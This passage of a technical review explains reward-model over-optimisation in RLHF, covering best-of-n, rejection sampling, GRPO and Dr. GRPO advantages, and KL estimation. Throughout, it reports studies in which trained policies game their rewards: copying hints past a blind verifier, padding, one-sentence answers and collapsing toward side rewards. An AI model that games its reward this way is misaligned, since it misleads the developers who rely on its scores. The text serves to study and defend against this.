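If p is 0.001, extra KL stops helping after about 4.1 nats (best-of-166) with 30,000 comparisons, and after about 6.4 nats (best-of-1,640) with 300,000. Ten times the data supports roughly ten times as many samples, but it raises the highest possible gain by only 25%. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so these numbers can't be used to set a limit on optimisation, but they suggest that collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make heavy optimisation safe.

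Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for the exponential reweighting that solves the KL-penalised objective exactly. The bound levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, because it describes the best result the data allow, and a particular reward model can do worse. Aouad and colleagues did not test repeated policy updates.

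### A single number for over-optimisation

Both of these laws use reward models that researchers trained for the purpose. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, took 14 publicly available reward models and asked whether a best-of-n trial predicts what happens when they are used. They sampled 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and fitted the curve d(α − βd) to both the proxy reward and the gold reward of the winners. Their degree of over-optimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

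$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}$$

where f is the gold curve, g the proxy curve and k the end of the measured range. If the area under the gold curve is 2 and the proxy curve lies above it throughout with an area of 3, γ is 0.5. They computed it once with a strong process reward model as the gold reward and once with the correctness of the answer.

γ was closely related to accuracy under best-of-64, which isn't surprising, since it comes from a best-of-n trial itself. The relation with PPO is more interesting. Across reward models, γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO (an r² above 0.7). PPO was too expensive to run with all 14, so this rests on ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other.

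Despite its name, γ reflects more than over-optimisation. A weak reward model that selects almost at random has a small area under its gold curve, so its γ is large even if the gold reward never falls. γ also depends on the method used to put the two rewards on a common scale. A developer should look at the curves before concluding from a high γ that a policy will hack the reward.

The trial needs over 500,000 inferences for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needs fewer and gives nearly the same result. They tried 16 benchmark designs on the same problems, varying the source and number of correct and incorrect solutions and the rule for counting a success. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained, with correctness as the gold reward.

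| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | What counts as success | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | Correct one beats all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
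| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Share of the nine pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row shows the design of the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the GPT-4 solutions are much longer, so a reward model can tell them apart without judging the mathematics. Restyling one solution three times adds little, because the three versions are still nearly the same solution. Using solutions written by a variety of models made the largest difference. The last design needs six scores per problem, or 3,000 in all, about 170 times fewer than the full trial.

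The benchmark design that best predicted γ was not the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends less on strict ranking than best-of-n does and more on a stable learning signal. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the spread of the reward model's scores affects how fast a policy learns. Kim and colleagues recommend using γ to check a benchmark, not as the target when designing one.

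All the γ results are for mathematics. Kim and colleagues also tested their benchmark design on code and safety by comparing it with best-of-16 results for nine reward models, but they did not measure γ or run PPO in that test. The design did better than RewardBench in both domains, though for safety only the rank correlation, above 0.6, was convincing.

### Checking the top of the ranking

The same stored responses can be used for a narrower test of whether the responses at the very top of the ranking are better than average. Gui and colleagues ran this test for 13 learned reward models on five tasks from PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they computed the tail excess of the top four of the 32 responses to each prompt.

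It was negative in six cases, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems where unit tests supply the gold reward and the rewards under test are learned. The failures took two forms. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other models, any selection lowered accuracy. Choosing the best of 32 programs with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B or the Nemotron reward model gave accuracies 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points below those of a randomly chosen program. Size did not prevent this, since the Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters, nearly fifty times as many as the others.

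To test whether the audit is useful in practice, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they used that half to choose a maximum n and measured whether the cap helped in the other half. Across the six bad cases, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 samples. A softer selection method, which doesn't always take the top response, gained almost exactly as much.

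A cap clearly helped in only nine of 130 half-tests. Tail excess in the first half predicted these nine cases with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ranking accuracy. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so these results don't show that tail excess is the better predictor. But it uses the same labels as ranking accuracy and also indicates the n at which harm begins. The spread of the top scores, which requires no gold labels, predicted the nine cases worse than chance.

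A reward model that shows no downturn with 32 responses per prompt could still show one at n = 64. Gui and colleagues used four reward models to score answers to problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K, with 256 answers per problem. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the curves had a statistically supported downturn. When they removed the question, one model, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at n = 4 and lost 6 points by n = 256. Much of that drop seems to have come from the change of format, and probably not from the model losing the information in the question. When they replaced the question with a fixed placeholder and kept the usual chat formatting, the drop was no longer distinguishable from noise. Before attributing a falling curve to the reward model, a developer should check that the trial formats its input as the training run will.

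### Rejection sampling as a stage of training

Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the winners of a best-of-n trial, so that a single response from the new policy resembles a winner from the old one. If fine-tuning reproduced the winners' distribution exactly, one round would move the policy as far as best-of-n does.

A second round compounds the first. After one round, a response falls below quantile u of the original ranking with probability uⁿ. The winner of n new responses falls below it only if all n do, which has probability u^(n²). Two ideal rounds of best-of-16 with the same reward model therefore equal best-of-256, and three equal best-of-4,096. The stock phrase from the earlier example, which appears in one response in 10,000 and outscores everything else, would spread like this:

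| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | Samples per prompt so far | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 48 | 34% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 64 | 99.9% |

Four rounds of rejection sampling use 64 samples per prompt in total, but apply as much selection pressure as a single selection from 65,536 samples. A few rounds can therefore expose flaws that a plain best-of-n trial of any practical size would miss.

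A real round can reinforce a behavior less or more than an ideal one. With 500 prompts, the first round generates 8,000 responses, and there is a 45% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case the round cannot reinforce it. But if most winning responses are long and confident, fine-tuning may make the policy write long, confident responses even to prompts where such responses never won.

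After each round, the developer needs a new pool, because the old labels describe the previous policy's responses. The most informative comparison is between single responses from the new policy and the old policy's winners at the same n. If the winners averaged 1.8 on the proxy and 70% on the gold measure, and the new policy averages 1.8 and 62%, the new policy has learned what the reward model scores highly but not all of what made the winners good. The formula for the KL divergence no longer applies, since fine-tuning only approximates the winners, so the developer should measure the divergence directly from the probabilities that the two models assign to the new responses. It is also worth repeating the gold curve and the tail excess on the new pool, and checking for sudden changes in length and formatting.

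The new pool may be less varied than the old one. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO. On the CodeContests problems, the chance that a single program was correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of at least one correct program among 128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They used online reinforcement learning with rewards from unit tests, so the result applies to rejection sampling with a learned reward only by analogy. If the same narrowing occurs there, a best-of-n trial after training covers a smaller range of responses than one before it, so a good result on the new pool doesn't rule out problems found in the old one.

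Retraining the reward model between rounds addresses the compounding. Using the fitted curve and simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by βd ln k. They did not test this prediction.

Developers have used rejection sampling both before online training and instead of it. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, is the best-known example of using it before. Its chat models went through five successive versions of RLHF. The first four used only rejection sampling, and Meta then applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model. Meta collected new human comparisons as the policy changed and retrained its reward models on them. One round made the model worse at writing rhyming verse, so Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the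 training data. To guard against over-optimisation, its researchers also scored each version with a separate reward model trained on public data. Those scores did not diverge from the scores of Meta's own reward models, and the researchers suspected that the regular retraining was one reason.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues proposed RAFT (Reward Ranked Fine-Tuning) in 2023 as a replacement for PPO. It samples several responses per prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeats the process with the new policy. Llama 3's main recipe (2024) also omitted PPO. Meta ran six rounds, each combining fine-tuning on rejection-sampled responses with DPO on new preference data. Beirami and colleagues describe other work that trains models to imitate the best-of-n distribution more directly.

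All these pipelines were meant to produce a better model, and they tested the reward model as a by-product. Unlike PPO and GRPO, though, they have natural stopping points between rounds, which are useful for testing. The policy is fixed and the selected responses are saved, so a developer can label a few hundred of them before deciding whether to continue.

### What selection reaches and what it misses

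Best-of-n is useful because it tests the reward model on responses that come from the actual policy and were selected for high proxy reward, which is true of hardly any benchmark response. It involves no RL training, so the learning rate, value model and clipping rule can't affect the result. If the gold reward of the selected responses falls at n = 8, either the reward model or the gold measure is at fault, and the developer knows this within hours. A policy in online training can sample the same overrated responses from its first step.

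A fall that begins only at n = 1,000 is less conclusive. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, so a moderate run may still bring a real improvement even if the reward model fails under extreme selection.

Best-of-n can miss hacks that online training would find, because the policy it samples from doesn't change. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave full reward to a single sentence announcing a solution, and GRPO training reached such responses within 100 steps. If the starting policy stopped after such a sentence once in 100,000 responses, best-of-1,024 would have about a 1% chance per prompt of sampling one. Online training can get there gradually, since slightly shorter solutions may score slightly higher and each update then makes the policy write more of them. Best-of-n can select a short solution, but that doesn't make later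 samples shorter. Rejection sampling can make them shorter because it updates the policy, though in large and infrequent steps.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, offer indirect evidence of how much can change during such a process. They trained small Qwen3 models to judge stories, some by writing out their reasoning first and others by giving only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every model size. Raychev et al. then used the judges in online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choice between them. In seven of eight matched comparisons, however, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from a larger gold judge.

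In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, a decline that no test of the starting policy would have measured. A policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge ended higher, at 542. Training with less accurate checkpoints from partway through a reasoning judge's training also sometimes produced better policies than training with the finished judge.

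The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model with the same kind of training as the winning judges, which may have favoured them. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall. The fixed pairs also consisted of stories by Reddit users rather than the policy. A best-of-n trial on the policy's own stories might have revealed some of the reasoning judges' weaknesses before training began, but Raychev and colleagues did not run one.

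## How group-relative training responds to reward model errors

Best-of-n uses only the top-scoring response to a prompt, but GRPO learns from every response in the group, so an error in one score can change what the policy learns from all the others. A developer can work out much of this effect from GRPO's advantage formula before training.

### The advantage in GRPO, Dr. GRPO and PPO

For a prompt with G sampled responses and proxy rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives response i the advantage

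$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's scores. Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The full loss also clips large changes and usually includes a KL term. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, omits the division and uses r_i − μ.

PPO subtracts a value model's prediction instead of μ. The value model trains alongside the policy on many prompts, so its prediction doesn't depend on which other responses the policy happened to sample. GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this measures relative quality rather than absolute correctness, so the least bad of four bad answers gets a positive advantage.

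Subtracting the group mean suits a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. GRPO removes that constant exactly, while a value model has to learn it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ is harder to justify, because it rescales the score differences, and the size of a Bradley-Terry score difference is the predicted log-odds that one response is preferred to the other.

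Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.74. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is about 0.019. The table shows the advantages for these scores and for several altered versions.

| Change to the scores | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.53, 0, −1.07, +1.60 | −0.01, 0, −0.02, +0.03 |
| Spread ten times wider | −0.53, 0, −1.07, +1.60 | −0.10, 0, −0.20, +0.30 |
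| 5 added to all four | −0.53, 0, −1.07, +1.60 | −0.01, 0, −0.02, +0.03 |
| 0.5 added to the first | +1.73, −0.59, −0.69, −0.45 | +0.37, −0.13, −0.15, −0.10 |
| 5 added to the first | +1.73, −0.58, −0.59, −0.56 | +3.74, −1.25, −1.27, −1.22 |

### Small differences, full-sized updates

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that shifting all the scores in a group or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. If the best and worst answers differ by 0.05, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators would prefer the best one 51% of the time. If the scores are multiplied by ten, the difference is 0.5 and the prediction is 62%, but GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that they depend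 only on which answer scored higher.

This matters most when the differences are smaller than the reward model's noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the probability that a noisy judge gives a response the correct advantage sign. If the response's true reward is Δ above the group mean, and each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

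where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take the four original scores as the true rewards and add noise of 0.05. The best answer then gets a positive advantage only 76% of the time. With the wider spread and the same noise, it does so almost every time.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned, Bradley-Terry-style reward model, with and without dividing by σ. Dropping the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged here by GPT-4o, from 57.0% to 61.2%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In mathematics, where a program marked answers right or wrong without noise, the division had little effect. The experiment measured final quality but did not directly test for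 reward hacking.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) links reward hacking in image generation to "illusory advantage". When a reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences, and the policy over-optimises them. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends filtering out prompts whose images receive similar rewards.

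Such prompts are harder to notice with a learned reward than with a right-or-wrong one. If a checker accepts or rejects every answer in a group, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of zero advantages rose from about 40% to 69% as Qwen2.5-7B trained on right-or-wrong rewards. A learned reward model almost never produces exact ties, so a group of equally good answers still causes a full-sized update.

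In the theory of Razin and colleagues, a reward model with little spread in its scores barely moves the policy. The division in GRPO also weakens this warning sign, because it rescales the small differences and the policy may then move at a normal speed in a direction set mostly by noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

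GRPO's division by the standard deviation of group rewards can distort training even when the reward is accurate. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), GRPO made policies overconfident when they predicted random outcomes, and removing the division left the advantages approximately unbiased. A developer who sees a policy grow overconfident should check whether it also does so without the division before blaming the reward model.

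### Shared errors and single errors

If the reward model overrates all four answers by 5 points because all four are padded, the advantages don't change, so the policy learns nothing from the error. It also doesn't learn to stop padding, because the group has no plain answer to compare with the padded ones. Similarly, late in a hacking run, once every response to a prompt uses the same exploit, as in the GRPO run that ended in one-sentence answers, the scores no longer push the policy away from it.

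An error in a single score, by contrast, also changes the other answers' advantages. Adding 0.5 to the first answer's score raises its advantage from −0.53 to +1.73 and lowers the fourth answer's from +1.60, the highest in the group, to −0.45. The policy becomes less likely to write the best of the four answers, even though the reward model's score for that answer hasn't changed. If PPO's value model had predicted 0.71 for this prompt, the first answer's advantage would be about +0.49 and the fourth's would still be +0.03. The value model might later learn to expect higher scores on the prompt, but the error would not immediately reverse the fourth answer's update.

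*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the same pattern for responses the reward model is uncertain about. Some of these responses get inflated scores, so training reinforces them, while good responses end up near or below the group's mean.

Dividing by the standard deviation does limit the effect of a single error. If G − 1 responses score the same and one scores higher, the high one gets an advantage of √(G − 1) and each of the others gets −1/√(G − 1), whatever the size of the gap. In a group of 16, these are 3.87 and −0.26. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantage grows with the error, as the last row of the table shows. The division is therefore safer when the reward model makes rare large errors than when it makes frequent small ones, which do less damage under Dr. GRPO.

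Group-relative training reinforces an exploit more strongly when few other responses in its group are accepted. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each accepted response gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of rejected to accepted responses. If a checker accepts 8 responses in a group of 16, each gets an advantage of 1. If it wrongly accepts one response and rejects the other 15, the accepted response gets 3.87.

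### Measuring agreement within groups

The direction of GRPO's first update depends on the starting policy's responses and their scores, which a developer can collect without training. This suggests that a developer could check the direction before a run, but the check is inferred from the formula and is not an established predictor of how the run will end.

The developer samples groups from the starting policy, using the group size, temperature and length limit planned for training, and computes each response's advantage from the proxy reward. Every response also needs a gold label, whereas a best-of-n trial may need them only for the winners. Subtracting the group's average gold reward from each response's gold reward gives its gold advantage. The developer then measures how often the proxy and gold advantages have the same sign, and how often the response with the highest proxy score also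 has the highest gold reward, alone or tied. Shuffling the proxy scores within each group gives the rates expected by chance. The developer counts groups whose gold rewards are all equal separately, because neither a positive nor a negative advantage is correct there and any update is unwarranted.

A third figure takes the size of the advantages into account. Averaging advantage times gold reward over a group gives

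$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i g_i = \rho\,\sigma_g$$

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold rewards within the group and σ_g is the standard deviation of the gold rewards. If updating one response had no effect on others, the sign of this average would show whether a small update raises or lowers the gold reward on that group. Responses from a language model share parameters, so it is only a rough guide. In the worked example, suppose the first three answers are right and the top-scoring one is wrong. All three non-zero advantages have the wrong sign, and the average is −0.40.

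Splitting the results by prompt type shows where the reward model fails, and splitting them by σ helps the developer choose a remedy. If agreement is near chance only where the scores are tightly clustered, that suggests noise, which the developer can reduce by filtering out those prompts or no longer dividing by σ. If agreement is poor where the scores are widely spread, the reward model makes large errors, and dropping the division would give those errors more weight.

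With 200 prompts and groups of eight, the check needs 1,600 gold labels. A top-rank agreement of 70% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or over 6 within a prompt type that has only 50 prompts. The sample would have about a 15% chance of containing the one-in-10,000 stock phrase at least once. The check also applies only to the first update, because the policy writes different responses after that.

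There is some evidence that the signs of advantages matter. *MC-GRPO* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K in groups of eight and reversed the signs of a random fraction of the advantages. Final accuracy fell as that fraction grew. Random reversals mostly waste training, but a reward model that consistently favours one kind of bad answer also trains the policy to produce it. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy, which also depends on whether a response scores above the policy's average, predicted training results only weakly, so sign agreement alone is unlikely to predict how a run will turn out.

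Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that wrong advantage signs often cause reward hacking, and calculate how easily each sign could flip. Many reward models compute the score from a list of internal features h with a final layer of weights w. The smallest change to w that would reverse the sign of response i's advantage is

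$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

where h̄ is the group's average features and A_i is the Dr. GRPO advantage. A small Δ_i means that a slightly different reward model would have pushed the response the other way. Their method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_i, which shrinks fragile advantages and reverses those with Δ_i below ε. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies on summarisation and instruction following, with another reward model as the gold measure. In most settings their method had a higher win rate than Dr. GRPO, an ensemble penalty and two other defences.

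A developer could compute Δ_i on stored groups without gold labels, but Δ_i can't replace those labels. Since A_i equals w·(h_i − h̄), Δ_i is the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and the response's difference from the group mean, h_i − h̄. If the reward model has firmly learned to reward padding, a padded response differs from the others in the direction of w, and its Δ_i is large. Δ_i can therefore identify responses where the sign of A_i is uncertain, but it misses those where the reward model is confidently wrong.

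### A verifier with a known blind spot

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how quickly GRPO can amplify an error. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of a learned reward model. In the paper's task, the policy must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a 12-digit hint in which only the last two digits are right, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

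The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, so each run sampled only 320 responses. On test prompts, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. With a starting mixture of 40% correct, 40% copied and 20% rejected, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

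Correct and copied answers in the same group get the same advantage, so the scores never favour copying. Moya and colleagues explain the shift with two quantities, "hack bias" and "leakage". Hack bias grows with the share of accepted responses that are wrong, because those responses then supply more of the update. Leakage measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted answers over correct ones. Sufficiently negative leakage stops the share of accepted responses that are wrong from growing.

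A wrong accepted response at the start therefore doesn't guarantee a decline. In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues set the starting acceptance rate at two-thirds and varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong. When 10% were wrong, acceptance and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose before falling, and at 50% it fell throughout. These simulations followed the plain gradient of the average reward, without groups or division by σ, so the failure is not specific to GRPO.

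Moya and colleagues also prove that a training log is not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors. The verifier's output doesn't depend on which accepted answers are correct, so the same log is consistent with all of them being correct or with many being wrong. Correctness labels distinguish these cases. When the researchers labelled a random quarter of accepted responses during training and used the labels to correct each update, the policy reached 95.2% correctness.

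The faulty verifier resembles a learned reward model in some respects. Both are fixed scorers with errors that the policy can exploit, and the argument about logs applies to any scorer whose output doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A developer therefore can't establish from proxy rewards alone that a learned reward is sound. The speed of the collapse is less likely to carry over to learned reward models, because the researchers planted the flaw, put the exploit in every prompt and trained the policy to use it before GRPO began. A learned reward model also gives graded scores, which might favour either the correct answer or the copied one from the start. Before the first update, 56% of accepted answers were wrong, so labelling a few dozen of them would have exposed the problem.

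### Scoring each response twice

A second score can supply some of the missing information. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each response in two ways and, before computing the group's advantages, reduces the influence of any response whose training score is much higher than its second score. If a lone overrated response gets a weight of 0.01 only after the advantages are computed, the other G − 1 responses still have the advantage of −1/√(G − 1) that it caused. Under STAR-GRPO, the overrated response's advantage is at most 0.01, and it lowers each of the others' advantages by at most 0.01/(G − 1), provided the fitted baseline is exact.

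Their test on medical questions is more relevant to learned judges. They trained Qwen3-4B in groups of 16 on scores from GPT-4o-mini, which judged answers against a written list of criteria. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the second score without seeing the criteria. An answer kept its full weight unless its training score exceeded the second score by more than 0.16. The weight fell to 0.49 at an excess of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results.

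| Measure on HealthBench-Hard | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two judges | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO had a slightly lower proxy reward and a higher independent score than ordinary GRPO, as a defence against reward hacking should, but most of the gap between the judges remained. STAR-GRPO also used a second judge's output, which ordinary GRPO lacked, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of having that information from the benefit of using it before the division.

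The other test used a deliberate technical fault. A Llama policy and a Qwen-based reward model have different vocabularies, so the same token number stands for different text in each. Ordinary GRPO passed the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model. The reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 that a reference answer scores, and responses grew to the 2,048-token limit by step 235. STAR-GRPO also scored the properly decoded text, and that score rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But in this test it optimised the decoded score directly, and the average weight never fell below 0.98, so the improvement probably came mostly from the correct decoding. A developer can check for this fault on stored responses by decoding each one to text, encoding it again with the reward model's tokenizer and comparing the scores.

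Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both scores in paired scoring equally, no test based on the difference between them can detect it. Two judges that both favour padding would give similar scores to a padded response, just as ensemble members that share an error would agree on the wrong score.

### Combining a learned score with other rewards

Developers often add a reward for brevity or format to the main reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combination can fail even when each reward is accurate. The experiments used hand-written rewards, so the results apply to learned rewards by analogy. The main reward was 1 for a correct mathematical answer. The additional reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens in one setting, and 1 for a negative final answer in the other, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the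 problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answer, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
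| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 17.4 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% additional, GRPO | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Additional reward only if correct, GRPO | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With equal weights, the brevity reward shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's average response to nine tokens, a bare guess. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the policy ends up pursuing the additional reward whenever it can obtain that reward more reliably than the main one, even if it starts out favouring the main one. In one of their examples, pursuing brevity always earns the brevity reward and earns the correctness reward 10% of the time. Pursuing correctness earns the correctness reward 91% of the time and the brevity reward 10% of the time. The totals are 1.10 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so any method that maximises the sum should end up pursuing brevity. Dr.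 GRPO and the exact policy gradient also do.

The failure at a 10% weight is different because dividing by the group's standard deviation contributes to it. If all the answers in a group are wrong and one is short, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.58 for the three longer answers and +1.73 for the short one, the same as if the additional reward had full weight. *EFRame* (2025) warns of the same effect when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds it in training agents with several steps per task. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would keep the short answer's advantage at 0.075.

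The results for Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward fit this explanation. After training with the 10% weight, nearly every answer was negative and 2% to 3% were correct, for a combined reward of about 0.12. Training on correctness alone gave 31% correct answers, which would score about 0.28 on the same combined reward. GRPO therefore moved the policy towards behaviour that scored lower on the reward it was trained to maximise. The same weight did not harm the 4-billion-parameter model, so a weight that works on a small trial model may not be safe on another.

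Giving the additional reward only for correct answers prevented the collapse in all four settings and still shortened responses by 33% to 44% under the brevity reward. To choose the condition, Li and colleagues trained a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and selected the reward that moved its policy least. This method selected correctness every time, though they caution that a small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward. If the condition is a learned score, the errors in that score remain.

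Developers who plan to mix a learned score with other rewards should run the group-agreement check on the combined reward. Checking the reward model alone would miss every failure in the table.

### Comparison with RLOO and PPO

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group, leaving out its own score. Its advantage works out as

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \mu)$$

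which is the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by a constant, 4/3 in a group of four. The signs are always the same, so a reward model that pushes honest responses down under one method does so under the other. *What Broke & Why* calls the practical difference between RLOO and GRPO modest at reasonable group sizes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both in a setting with a planted loophole. A measure of shortcut use rose sharply under both once the policy found the loophole. This evidence concerns a planted flaw and applies to learned rewards only by analogy.

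PPO can over-optimise reward models too. It did so with the learned reward models of Gao and colleagues, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes PPO's relatively poor results on Alpaca-7B to severe over-optimisation.

Some sources claim that group-relative training protects against reward model errors. *ERPO* (2026) argues that normalisation prevents reward hacking because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so no response can gain without another losing. But an overrated response can gain at the expense of honest ones, as it does in the worked example, where the advantages always add up to zero. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) credits GRPO with limiting the errors that imperfect preference models cause. GRPO does cancel an error shared by the whole group, and dividing by the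 standard deviation caps the effect of a single extreme score. Neither helps when the reward model consistently scores one kind of bad response above the good ones in the same group.

None of these works compares GRPO and PPO on the same learned reward model with matched policies and amounts of training. The evidence shows that group-relative methods are exploitable in different ways from PPO, but not that they are easier to exploit. A reward model that resisted hacking under PPO still needs testing with the group size and normalisation planned for GRPO, because those settings change which of its errors affect the policy.

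## KL divergence as a measure of drift

PPO, GRPO and rejection sampling all move the policy away from the reference policy, and KL divergence measures how far. A developer can calculate it throughout a run using only the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled responses, without collecting gold labels. The result depends on the choice of estimator, though, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the reward model is still reliable.

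### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

An exact calculation would need a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. A language model writes one token at a time, and the divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. For a token sampled from the policy, let q be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

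$$k_1 = -\ln q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \ln q$$

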